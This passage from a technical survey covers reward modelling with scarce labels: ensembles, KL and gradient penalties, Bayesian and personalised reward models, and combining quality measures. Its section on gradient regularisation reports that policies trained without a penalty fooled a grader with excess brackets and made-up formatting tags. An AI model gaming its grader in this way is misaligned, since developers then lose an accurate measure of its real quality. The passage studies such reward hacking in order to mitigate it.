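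Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained much smaller reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the 0.6-billion-parameter models, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak at that size. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. Both logarithmic curves imply that the benefit of extra labels diminishes quickly.

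The small end of that range is less informative than it looks. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, whereas a developer with 600 labels would normally spread them over hundreds of prompts. The theory also assumes that a comparison provides no information about outputs nobody compared, but a neural reward model is meant to generalise to such outputs. The share p represents this generalisation only crudely.

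### What averaging several models can remove

If random errors cause the trouble, averaging several reward models should help. Suppose each of m models has an error with average zero and variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation c. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by m². There are m variances of v and m(m − 1) covariances of cv, so

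variance of the average = [mv + m(m − 1)cv] / m² = v × [c + (1 − c)/m].

As m grows, the second term approaches zero, so adding models can't bring the variance below cv. The table shows an ensemble of five models with v = 1. "Disagreement" is the average squared difference between a model's score and the ensemble's average.

| Correlation c | Variance of the average of five | Limit with unlimited models | Expected disagreement among five |
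|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Developers often treat disagreement between ensemble members, shown in the last column, as a measure of uncertainty. By this measure, an ensemble looks most confident when its members share their mistakes. In the bottom row, the members barely disagree, although their average is almost as wrong as a single model.

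Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining five reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. One took the average score and another the lowest. The third used

average score − λ × disagreement,

which is a rough version of the pessimistic estimate for linear rewards. All five members started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. Only the order of the data and the random starting weights of the head differed.

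For reward models with 44 million parameters, the ensembles improved the final true reward of best-of-n sampling by about 30% over a single model. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the improvement was about 75%. The plain average still overoptimised with the flipped labels, but the two cautious methods did not, even at 12,500 answers per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

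The large gain with flipped labels suggests that much of the error caused by the wrong labels differed between ensemble members, even though they all trained on the same labels. The members also trained for five passes through the data, which is enough to overfit many reward models, so there was probably more variance than usual for averaging to remove. An ensemble of well-regularised models might gain less.

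Ensembling doesn't remove errors that come from the data or the pretrained model. If annotators preferred long answers, or the pretrained network doesn't represent some kind of mistake, every member of the ensemble will have the same flaw. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", a phrase from their paper's title. They found ensembles more effective when the members had been pretrained separately from different random seeds, according to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024). Separate pretraining lowers c in the formula, but few developers can afford to pretrain a language model several times.

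Ensembles that need less compute tend to have a higher c. *Scalable Ensembling* puts several linear heads on one shared network and takes the lowest score, so the heads share any fault in the network's features. Ramé and colleagues proposed weight averaging for reward models in 2024 under the name WARM. It combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one, so that only one has to run during policy training. For linear heads on the same frozen features, averaging the weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging the outputs, so the limit cv still applies. For whole networks the match is only approximate, and it depends on the models having started from the same pretrained weights, which also keeps c high.

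### A sparse Bayesian reward model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build uncertainty into a single model. Instead of feeding the hidden state straight to a linear head, they use it to set probability distributions for a number of factors, none of which can be negative. The reward is

r = Σ (strength of the factor in this answer) × (general weight of the factor).

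The general weights are also uncertain and can't be negative. Training maximises the probability of the human choices minus a KL penalty that keeps both sets of distributions close to ones that favour values near zero. Only a few factors should then be active in any answer, and a factor that predicts preferences unreliably should get almost no weight.

Duan and colleagues used the same training collection and small Gemma model as the GRM tests. With 40,000 comparisons, their model ranked 74.2% of held-out comparisons correctly, 2.7 points more than GRM. On HHH-Alignment it scored 83.6%, a lead of 4.9 points. On RewardBench, their model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary one trained on 20,000. That is impressive, though the ordinary model gained little from extra data. Its RewardBench score rose by only 3.7 points when the training set grew from 40,000 comparisons to 400,000.

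The model also relied less on length. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But its overall RM-Bench result implies that its accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% to about 36%. It still scored the worse answer higher nearly two thirds of the time, so removing most of the correlation with length did not make it reliably pick the better answer.

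The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.00001 in the preferred setting, so some of the benefit may come from the restricted form of the reward rather than the Bayesian treatment of uncertainty.

The evidence about optimisation itself is weaker. Duan and colleagues report that best-of-n sampling eventually overoptimised an ordinary reward model but not theirs. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a larger version of their reward model, and two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from before and after training. On average, the experts preferred the trained model's answer in 51% of pairs and the original's in 31%, but one expert's margin was narrower, at 52% to 42%. The experts didn't compare answers from a policy trained the same way on an ordinary reward model, so the results can't show how much the new design contributed.

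### What a KL penalty restrains

A KL penalty leaves the reward model alone and restrains the policy. Training maximises

average learned reward − β × KL(policy ‖ initial policy),

where β now stands for the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form: it multiplies the initial probability of each output by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose an output has an initial probability of one in a thousand and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above everything else. Its probability rises to 1.2% with β = 2, 13% with β = 1, and 96% with β = 0.5.

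Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, the weight on the KL penalty. So if regularisation shrinks all rewards by the same factor, a stronger KL penalty can replace it. Uniform shrinkage doesn't change which output scores highest, so it has no effect on best-of-n sampling.

Regularisation that changes rewards unevenly can correct a wrong ranking, for example by lowering the scores of answers that the labels hardly cover. A KL penalty cannot do this, because when two outputs start out equally likely, the optimal policy favours the one with the higher learned reward, whatever the value of β. The penalty depends on how unlikely an output was under the initial policy, not on how well the labels cover it. It therefore works well as a substitute for uneven regularisation when the reward model's errors are concentrated in outputs the initial policy rarely produces. It offers little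 protection against common outputs that are overrated, such as answers that flatter the user, and it also holds back rare outputs that are good.

In principle, no KL penalty would be needed if each learned reward equalled the average true reward given all the labels, because the top-scoring output would then be as good, on average, as its score. Aouad and colleagues use such a reward in their proofs. Computing it requires knowing the prior distribution of true rewards, including for kinds of output that nobody has labelled. In the example with odd answers, the reward model would have to identify those answers and score them at −2.

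KL penalties and cautious ensembles partly substitute for each other. In tests by Coste and colleagues, a single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which clearly reduced performance. The cautious ensembles needed a weight of only 0.01, with no notable loss of performance. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping. It ended the optimisation sooner but did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the initial policy, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

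If the penalty mostly stops training early, a developer could instead look for the right time to stop. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised the policy against one reward model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first no longer carried over to the second. With 200 labels, this method would leave 100 for each reward model, and the check would still miss any error that both share.

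### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restrain the policy in another way. If a small change to an answer makes its learned reward jump, they argue, the jump is probably an error, because true quality rarely changes so abruptly. Policies that exploit such errors should sit on narrow peaks, where a slight change to the policy's weights lowers the reward sharply. Their method maximises

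average learned reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²,

where the gradient measures how quickly the average reward changes as the policy's weights change. To estimate the extra term, the program computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly in that direction and computes it again. This costs little. In one of their tests, generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.15 seconds with the penalty and 0.06 without it.

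Ackermann and colleagues also prove that a reward model must make errors if its rewards differ too much between similar answers. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers can differ by at most a, but their learned rewards differ by more than b, where b is larger than a. If this holds for a share P of the policy's answer pairs, the reward model's loss over all the policy's pairs exceeds the best possible loss by at least 2(σ(b) − σ(a))²P. With a = 0.5, b = 3 and P = 10%, that is 0.022. The link from weights to answers is looser, because the proof assumes that outputs vary continuously, and text does not.

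Qwen policies of three sizes were trained using preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged how often their answers beat reference answers.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No restraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, regularly re-centred on the current policy | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
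| Gradient penalty, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers tuned the strength of each method separately, so the comparison with the KL penalty is reasonably fair. They also repeated the process for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with three reward models. The gradient penalty's advantage was greatest with the less accurate reward models, while re-centring the KL penalty did slightly better with the most accurate one. This is encouraging for developers with few labels, though the experiments did not vary the number of labels.

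The gradient penalty did even better in a test where another language model graded answers to school maths problems. Training without a penalty reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Training with a KL penalty raised it to 55.5%, and training with the gradient penalty raised it to 67.8%. In these experiments, policies trained without a penalty learned to fool the grader with excess brackets and made-up formatting tags.

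Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour regions where the learned reward is flat but wrong. This may matter a good deal when labels are scarce. An error in a linear head's weights shifts the reward steadily in one direction, without creating a narrow peak. If the head overrates long answers, for instance, each extra sentence adds a little undeserved reward. The gradient penalty doesn't specifically discourage such an error, and an ensemble can't detect it if all the members share it.

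### Collecting labels as the policy changes

Fresh human labels on the policy's new outputs can correct both kinds of error, provided that annotators notice the problem. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Adding up the stages gives

R = k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

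which is βd log k more than training in one stage. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same throughout and that the distances simply add up.

Four stages would then add 1.39βd. But a developer with only 2,000 labels in total can collect only 500 new ones per stage. A reward model trained on those alone would have worse values of α and β, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it would have been little better than chance. Keeping the earlier labels avoids starting from scratch each time, but by the last stage three quarters of the data would describe outputs from earlier versions of the policy.

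## Learning one person's preferences from a few comparisons

Most reward models learn from many people's labels at once. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out that this amounts to assuming a single user with the population's average preferences. That assumption makes the models less accurate when tastes differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs answers that follow a particular user's criteria with answers that violate them, and the best existing reward model picked the right one 75.94% of the time. A system that adapts to each user could do better, but it may have only ten or twenty comparisons from that user.

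A developer can fit a separate model to each person's labels, fit one model to everyone's labels, or start from the population average and move part of the way towards each person's own labels. Statisticians call the third option partial pooling.

### How far to trust one person's labels

Suppose each person has a true value θ for some trait, such as how much they like short answers. Across people, θ has average μ and variance T. Each label equals θ plus noise with variance S, and one person gives n labels with average ȳ. The partially pooled estimate is

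estimate = μ + B(ȳ − μ).

With B = 1 it ignores everyone else, and with B = 0 it ignores the person. The error is B(ȳ − θ) − (1 − B)(θ − μ). Its two parts are uncorrelated, so on average over people and labels

expected squared error = B² × S/n + (1 − B)² × T.

The first term is variance from having few labels. The second is squared bias from treating the person as more average than they are. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives B × S/n = (1 − B) × T, so the best weight is

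B = T / (T + S/n).

The table uses T = 0.25 and S = 1.

| Labels per person (n) | Weight on own labels (B) | Expected squared error, fitted alone | Fitted together | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.042 |

With four labels from a person, fitting a model to that person alone and fitting one model to everyone are equally bad, and partial pooling halves the error. With twenty labels, partial pooling is only slightly better than fitting the person alone.

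Those figures overstate how informative comparisons are. If two answers differ by one unit of the trait, choosing between them gives no more information than a direct rating with noise variance S = 4, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. At that noise level, even twenty comparisons get a weight of only 0.56.

Nobody knows T in advance, but the labels reveal it. People's averages vary by T + S/n, so any spread beyond S/n comes from real differences between people. The James-Stein estimator, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, uses this. In the version that shrinks k people towards their own overall average,

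B = 1 − (k − 3) × (S/n) / (sum of squared distances of people's averages from the overall average).

With 20 people, four labels each and a sum of 8.5, B is 1 − 17 × 0.25/8.5, or 0.5. If the formula gives a negative number, B is set to zero. Stein's result here guarantees a lower total error than fitting each person separately, provided there are at least four people and the noise is normally distributed with known variance. The guarantee covers only the total, so some people's estimates can get worse.

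Partial pooling is also a ridge penalty. The same estimate minimises

Σ (y − θ)² + (S/T) × (θ − μ)²,

with the bell curve that ridge assumes now describing how people's values vary, centred on μ instead of zero. An ordinary ridge penalty therefore suits a trait on which the average person is neutral.

### Mixing a few shared reward functions

People differ in more than one trait, and ten comparisons can't determine thousands of weights. Researchers therefore often write person i's reward for answer y to prompt x as

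r_i(x, y) = Σ w_ij × φ_j(x, y),

where everyone shares the J reward functions φ_j and only the weights w_ij are personal. One function might score brevity and another formality. Labels from many people determine the functions, which leaves only J numbers to learn about a new user. This is already a severe form of shrinkage, because it assumes that people don't differ in any other way.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called PReF. It arranges the training labels in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition, which summarises a table by a few patterns, supplies starting values. Training then adjusts the weights and a neural network for the functions together, to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Results varied much more between runs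 when training started from random values.

PReF also needs an L2 penalty on people's weights, because doubling every function and halving every weight leaves all rewards unchanged. Without the penalty, the weights or the functions tended to become very large. Using more than about six functions brought little improvement when each new user gave 40 answers.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe* (short for low-rank reward modelling), also fit the reward functions and each person's weights together. Each function is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers from a frozen reward model. A person's weights on these functions must be non-negative and sum to one, which keeps them finite without a penalty. But the model can then represent someone who dislikes what one function rewards only if another function rewards the opposite.

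### Fitting a new user and choosing the questions

Once the functions are fixed, finding a new user's weights is a small logistic regression. LoRe keeps the sum-to-one rule, while PReF uses a ridge penalty of strength β. PReF also chooses which questions to ask. Let φ now be the list of differences between two answers' scores on the J functions. After some questions, the program computes

H = Σ p(1 − p)φφᵀ + βI,

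where p is the predicted chance of the user choosing the first answer. It looks for the new question with the largest φᵀH⁻¹φ among differences of the same size, which is the one whose result it can predict least reliably.

Suppose there are two functions, length and formality, and a user has answered five questions about length, each with a difference of 1 and p near 0.5. With β = 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.74 for another question about length and 10 for one about formality. PReF would then generate two answers that differ in formality and ask which the user prefers. Zhu and colleagues' advice to label the worst-covered pairs follows the same principle. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

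The accuracy test used 84 users simulated by a language model. Each user had two traits, such as liking long answers. The table compares PReF with two earlier methods. Variational preference learning (VPL) condenses a user's choices into a short vector, which a shared reward model takes as input. PAL gives each user an ideal point and scores answers by their distance from it.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
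|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Shenfeld and colleagues call these figures AUC in their text but win rates in the caption. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF.

### Simulated users and real people

On PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users, LoRe predicted 93.3% of new users' choices from nine comparisons each when users were very diverse, compared with 86.4% for one shared model. But PersonalLLM matches LoRe's assumptions exactly, because it creates each user as a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

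Real people are a harder test. The PRISM dataset records conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy on new PRISM users who had each supplied fewer than four comparisons, ten percentage points higher than a shared model's accuracy. They also used comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, with 50 labels from each new annotator.

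Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, and Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, later reran LoRe on both datasets. The table gives accuracy on new users. In the summary test, each of the other annotators supplied 100 training labels.

| Who ran the test | PRISM, shared model | PRISM, LoRe | Summaries, shared model | Summaries, LoRe |
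|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | 59.0% | 61.0% |

Neither rerun found any benefit on PRISM, and the benefit on summaries shrank to one or two points. Lee and colleagues used a different base model, but Cai and colleagues followed the original setup closely, using embeddings from the same family of reward models and 20 random splits of nearly the same people. The ten-point gain is hard to rely on until someone explains the discrepancy.

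The formula for B predicts small gains when people differ little compared with the noise in their labels. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the five busiest annotators in the summary data each agreed with the majority vote 81% to 87% of the time, which leaves little for personalisation to add.

In PReF's own test on real people, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's answer and a version adapted to them. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent judgements would give, which suggests that some volunteers benefited much more than others.

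This is encouraging, especially because the reward functions came from simulated users. But nobody compared a volunteer's adapted answer with one adapted to someone else, so some of the wins may come from changes that most people would have liked.

Simulated users remain common in this research. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026), a paper on further training a reward model for each user, tests its method on PersonalLLM and two datasets with constructed preferences.

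### Using the population's weights as well

Lee and colleagues object that PReF and LoRe estimate each new user's weights in isolation. The shared reward functions are learned from other people's preferences, but the fit ignores which weights are common among those people. PReF's ridge penalty pulls the weights towards zero, where all answers score the same. When the user has made very few comparisons, the penalty shrinks the scores but leaves their ranking almost entirely to the user's own choices.

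That did little harm with PReF's simulated characters, because opposite traits were equally common and the average user was roughly neutral. It may explain why PReF did badly when Lee and colleagues reran it on PersonalLLM, where users have much in common. With very diverse users, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for people in the training data but 81.1% for new ones, while a shared model predicted 90.5%.

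Cai and colleagues instead learn one set of starting weights for everyone. During training, the program adapts these weights to a tenth of a user's labels, tests the result on the other nine tenths, and adjusts the starting weights and shared functions to improve it. A new user's weights begin at these starting weights and move by only one or a few gradient steps. Stopping this early shrinks them towards the weights learned from the population.

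This method beat a shared model using the same embeddings by 0.7 percentage points on new PRISM users and 1.2 points on summaries. Without the learned starting point, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the shared model's 64.2%.

Lee and colleagues' own method turns each of a user's choices into a bell curve over possible preferences. It then combines the curves, giving more weight to narrower ones, much as partial pooling does with less noisy evidence. On new PRISM users it reached about 62%, against 60.2% for the shared model. So the 2026 methods improve on a shared model for real people, but only by one or two percentage points when each person has given a handful of comparisons.

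### People far from the average

Partial pooling minimises the average error, and people with unusual preferences pay for it. If someone's true value is a distance δ from the average, their own expected squared error is

B² × S/n + (1 − B)² × δ².

In the example with four labels, the error is 0.06 for someone exactly at the average and 0.31 for someone two standard deviations away. A model fitted only to the second person's labels would have a lower error, 0.25. Fitting only to a person's own labels is better for anyone more than √(1 + 1/B) standard deviations from the average. In this example the threshold is 1.73, and about 8% of people are beyond it if preferences follow a bell curve.

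In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on two datasets that they had adapted to contain minorities. In PersonalLLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among other users. In DSP, three minority types each made up 5% of users. GPO is a small network that predicts a person's choices from their earlier ones, and P-RLHF learns a separate code for each known user.

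| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, extra weight on minorities | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

A reward model can have good average accuracy and still do very poorly for a minority of users. On DSP, the shared model was wrong about minority users' preferences more than two thirds of the time. Personalisation didn't reliably help. GPO did worse than the shared model for PersonalLLM's minority, but in Dong and colleagues' tests on simulated users, it was the best method at adapting to new users from 30 to 300 comparisons.

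Evidence from real people is weaker. Cai and colleagues found that even their own method was only about 38% accurate for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, which is below chance. But they held out only about three conversations per person, so some people would score low by luck. If true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the bottom tenth would average about 37%.

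Fitting a model only to an unusual person's labels can make it worse at other tasks. Dong and colleagues studied a simulated user who agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. A shared model predicted this user's preferences poorly, a separate model captured them, and a model trained on everyone's labels that took account of who gave each one captured them only partly. But fine-tuning an existing reward model on one user's labels reduced its performance on safety and reasoning tests, by up to 20% on the datasets with the most disagreement. Labels about style provide little evidence about safety. A developer could therefore shrink safety-related weights strongly towards the population's values and let style weights vary more, which means using a different T for each trait.

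One reply to the objection is to shrink each person's estimate towards a group average instead of the population average. Suppose 90% of people have a true value of 0.17 and 10% have −1.5, which again gives an average of zero and a T of 0.25. A group-level method could use a person's labels to pick the more probable group, then use that group's value as the estimate. The table shows the expected squared error, with S = 1.

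| Person and number of labels | Fitted alone | Shrunk towards everyone | Assigned to a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 4 labels | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Minority, 4 labels | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Majority, 10 labels | 0.10 | 0.05 | less than 0.01 |
| Minority, 10 labels | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

With four labels per person, the method misclassifies about one in six minority members as majority members, so the minority would still do better with predictions based only on their own labels. With ten, such mistakes are rare and knowing the groups helps everyone. Real groups are less uniform, and a method that has to find them in the data may miss the smallest.

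Lee and colleagues' method uses a prior of this kind, a mixture of several bell curves. Replacing it with a single bell curve lowered accuracy on new users from 95.1% to 91.4% on PersonalLLM, and by 1.3 and 1.6 points on the two datasets from real people. These are averages over all users, so they don't measure how much minorities gained. *P-GenRM* (2026) also combines a person's own feedback with that of group prototypes. In a test on users with little feedback, its rank correlation averaged 0.638, compared with 0.581 for a method of the same size that writes a persona for each user.

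PAFO uses groups only during training. It fits a specialist reward model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's reward gaps on that group's comparisons. On PersonalLLM, this raised minority accuracy from P-RLHF's 70.3% to 75.0% without lowering accuracy for the majority. The minority specialist reached 86.7%, so the combined model achieved less than a third of the specialist's gain over P-RLHF. The developer must also know which group each training user belongs to.

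Another option is to ask unusual people more questions. In the original example, someone two standard deviations from the average needs 11 labels to get the accuracy that someone one standard deviation away gets from four. PReF's rule for choosing questions won't identify such people, because its uncertainty estimate depends mainly on which questions it has already asked, not on whether the answers were surprising. A developer could instead keep asking whenever the population's model predicts a person's first few answers badly. Some of those people will just have answered carelessly, but the extra labels reduce the noise in their answers too.

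## Combining correlated quality measures with fewer than 100 ratings

A developer with 40 or 80 ratings of a new application can combine ready-made quality measures instead of training a reward model on text. A measure might be a readability formula, an existing reward model, or a language model that grades one criterion from 1 to 5 (an "LLM judge"). The developer then needs the ratings only to estimate how much weight to give each measure. But good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, so the measures are strongly correlated. Such correlation among input features is called collinearity, and it makes their separate weights hard to estimate precisely.

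### What a correlation of 0.95 does

Suppose a developer scores outputs for clarity and brevity, rescales both measures to mean zero and variance 1, and finds a correlation of 0.95 between them. There are 40 ratings, with noise variance 1. The two principal directions are the sum and the difference of the measures, each divided by √2. The data have variance 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 along the sum and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 along the difference. By the earlier formula, a least-squares weight here has variance 1/(n × d), so

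variance of the weight on the sum = 1/(40 × 1.95) = 0.013

variance of the weight on the difference = 1/(40 × 0.05) = 0.5.

The variance of a prediction is the sum of these, each multiplied by the variance of the new cases along its direction. While the correlation holds, this is 1.95 × 0.013 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the correlation vanishes, new cases have variance 1 in both directions, and the prediction variance is 0.013 + 0.5, or about 0.51, which is ten times as large. This could easily happen once someone uses the score. For example, a system trained to write briefly may leave out explanations, so that its shorter answers are no longer clearer.

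A held-out test on current outputs can barely detect errors in the fitted weights. The expected squared error is 1.05 with the fitted weights and 1.00 with perfect weights, and with 40 test ratings, chance typically shifts the measured error by about 0.2. In-distribution tests can hide the effects of collinearity because weight errors add little to the test error in directions where current outputs vary little.

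If two correlated measures each have a true weight of 0.5, each fitted weight is typically off by 0.51, while their sum is typically off by only 0.16. In nearly a third of samples, one of the two measures would get a negative weight, which would wrongly imply that raters dislike a quality such as clarity.

A ridge penalty of 0.1 shrinks the estimate along the sum to 95% (1.95/2.05) of its unpenalised value and the estimate along the difference to 33% (0.05/0.15). How much this shrinkage helps depends on the true weights.

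| True weights (clarity, brevity) | Least squares, correlation holds | Ridge, correlation holds | Least squares, correlation vanishes | Ridge, correlation vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 1, 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 1.5, −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

The entries are expected squared errors, excluding noise in the ratings. Ridge does very well when the two measures matter equally, because it pulls their weights toward each other, but it does badly in the last row, where raters prefer the longer of two equally clear answers.

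With more ratings of the same kind, the developer would need 1,560, or 39 times as many, to learn the difference as precisely as 40 ratings determine the sum. Choosing outputs on which the measures disagree takes far fewer ratings. Picking 40 outputs across which clarity and brevity are uncorrelated reduces the variance along the difference from 0.5 to 0.025.

### How redundant are real measures?

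*The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic measures with human ratings on nine datasets, before LLM judges were common. The automatic measures agreed more with one another than with human ratings. On average, two automatic measures ordered 20% of pairs of systems differently, while an automatic measure and a human rating ordered 35% differently. Combining all the automatic measures with boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) rarely gave a correlation above 0.4 with human ratings on held-out data.

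LLM judges are better measures, but they are redundant too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. By the formula given earlier for averaging reward models, the average of nine such judges has 0.391 + 0.609/9 = 0.459 times the error variance of one judge. That is equivalent to averaging about 2.18 independent judges, and adding more equally correlated judges could not raise this number above 2.56.

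### How AutoMetrics builds a score

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, tackle both problems, weak measures and few ratings, with a four-step procedure:

1. Generate new measures for the task. A language model looks at highly rated and poorly rated outputs and proposes criteria that might separate them. By default this produces ten single-criterion judges, five judges with detailed rubrics, one with rated examples in its prompt and one with an automatically tuned prompt.
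2. Add a bank of 48 existing measures, including several reward models, and narrow the pool to 30. A search program and a language model do this by reading a description of each measure.
3. Score the rated outputs with the 30 measures, standardise the scores and fit a regression. Keep the five measures with the largest weights, refit, and remove any generated measure whose weight is negative.
4. Write a report that lists the chosen measures with their weights.

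Ryan and colleagues chose partial least squares (PLS) for the regression because it can handle correlated measures and about as many measures as ratings. The measures are the columns of a matrix X and the ratings form a vector y, all centred on zero. PLS with one component finds the unit-length weight vector w that maximises the squared covariance between the combined score Xw and y.

That covariance is w·c, where c = Xᵀy/n lists each measure's covariance with the ratings. For a fixed length of w, w·c is largest when w points in the same direction as c, so w is proportional to Xᵀy. An ordinary one-variable regression then sets the overall scale.

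Ridge arrives at the same direction when its penalty is very strong. In the earlier formula for its weights, (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n, the term λI swamps XᵀX/n as λ grows, so the weights approach Xᵀy/(nλ). They shrink towards zero, but their proportions settle on those of Xᵀy. One-component PLS is therefore ridge with an infinite penalty, rescaled to a sensible size. (For yes/no ratings, this direction also runs from the average negative example to the average positive one, as in the class-mean probes of a later section.)

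Because the measures are standardised, each PLS weight is proportional to that measure's own correlation with the ratings and does not depend on how the measures correlate with one another. This makes the method very stable, since it does not estimate the difference between clarity and brevity, but it introduces bias that more ratings cannot remove. In the example above, with unlimited ratings, PLS would give clarity and brevity weights of 0.51 and 0.49 even if only clarity mattered. If the true weights were 1.5 and −0.5, it would give 0.53 and 0.48.

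PLS also counts duplicate measures repeatedly. Suppose four of five measures are copies of a clarity score and the fifth measures accuracy. Clarity and accuracy are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with the ratings. PLS gives all five measures the same weight, so clarity counts four times as much as accuracy, and the combined score has a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings. Weighting clarity and accuracy equally would raise this to 0.42. A ridge penalty of 0.1 would make the weights nearly equal, with clarity counting 1.07 times as much as accuracy.

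The toolkit uses PLS by default but also offers ridge, lasso and a mixture of the two, according to PyPI's *Automatically generate evaluators that approximate human judgements*.

### Results on five tasks

Ryan and colleagues tested the procedure on ratings of simplified sentences (360 in all), chatbot answers (20,324), product descriptions (100), code suggestions (5,204) and travel plans (72). They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that a score orders the same way as the raters, minus the share it orders the opposite way. The usual version of τ can't exceed about 0.71 when the ratings are only thumbs up or thumbs down, so values can't be compared across columns.

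| Method | Simplification | Chat | Products | Code | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single existing measure | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.074 |
| Boosted trees on existing measures | 0.127 | 0.204 | −0.214 | 0.025 | −0.119 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.223 |
| One judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.272 | 0.259 | 0.161 | 0.069 | 0.199 |
| AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | 0.321 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.160 | −0.034 |
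| One judge, Qwen3-32B | 0.294 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.025 | 0.276 |
| Three invented criteria, Qwen3-32B | 0.042 | 0.260 | 0.232 | 0.071 | 0.353 |
| AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.145 | 0.365 |

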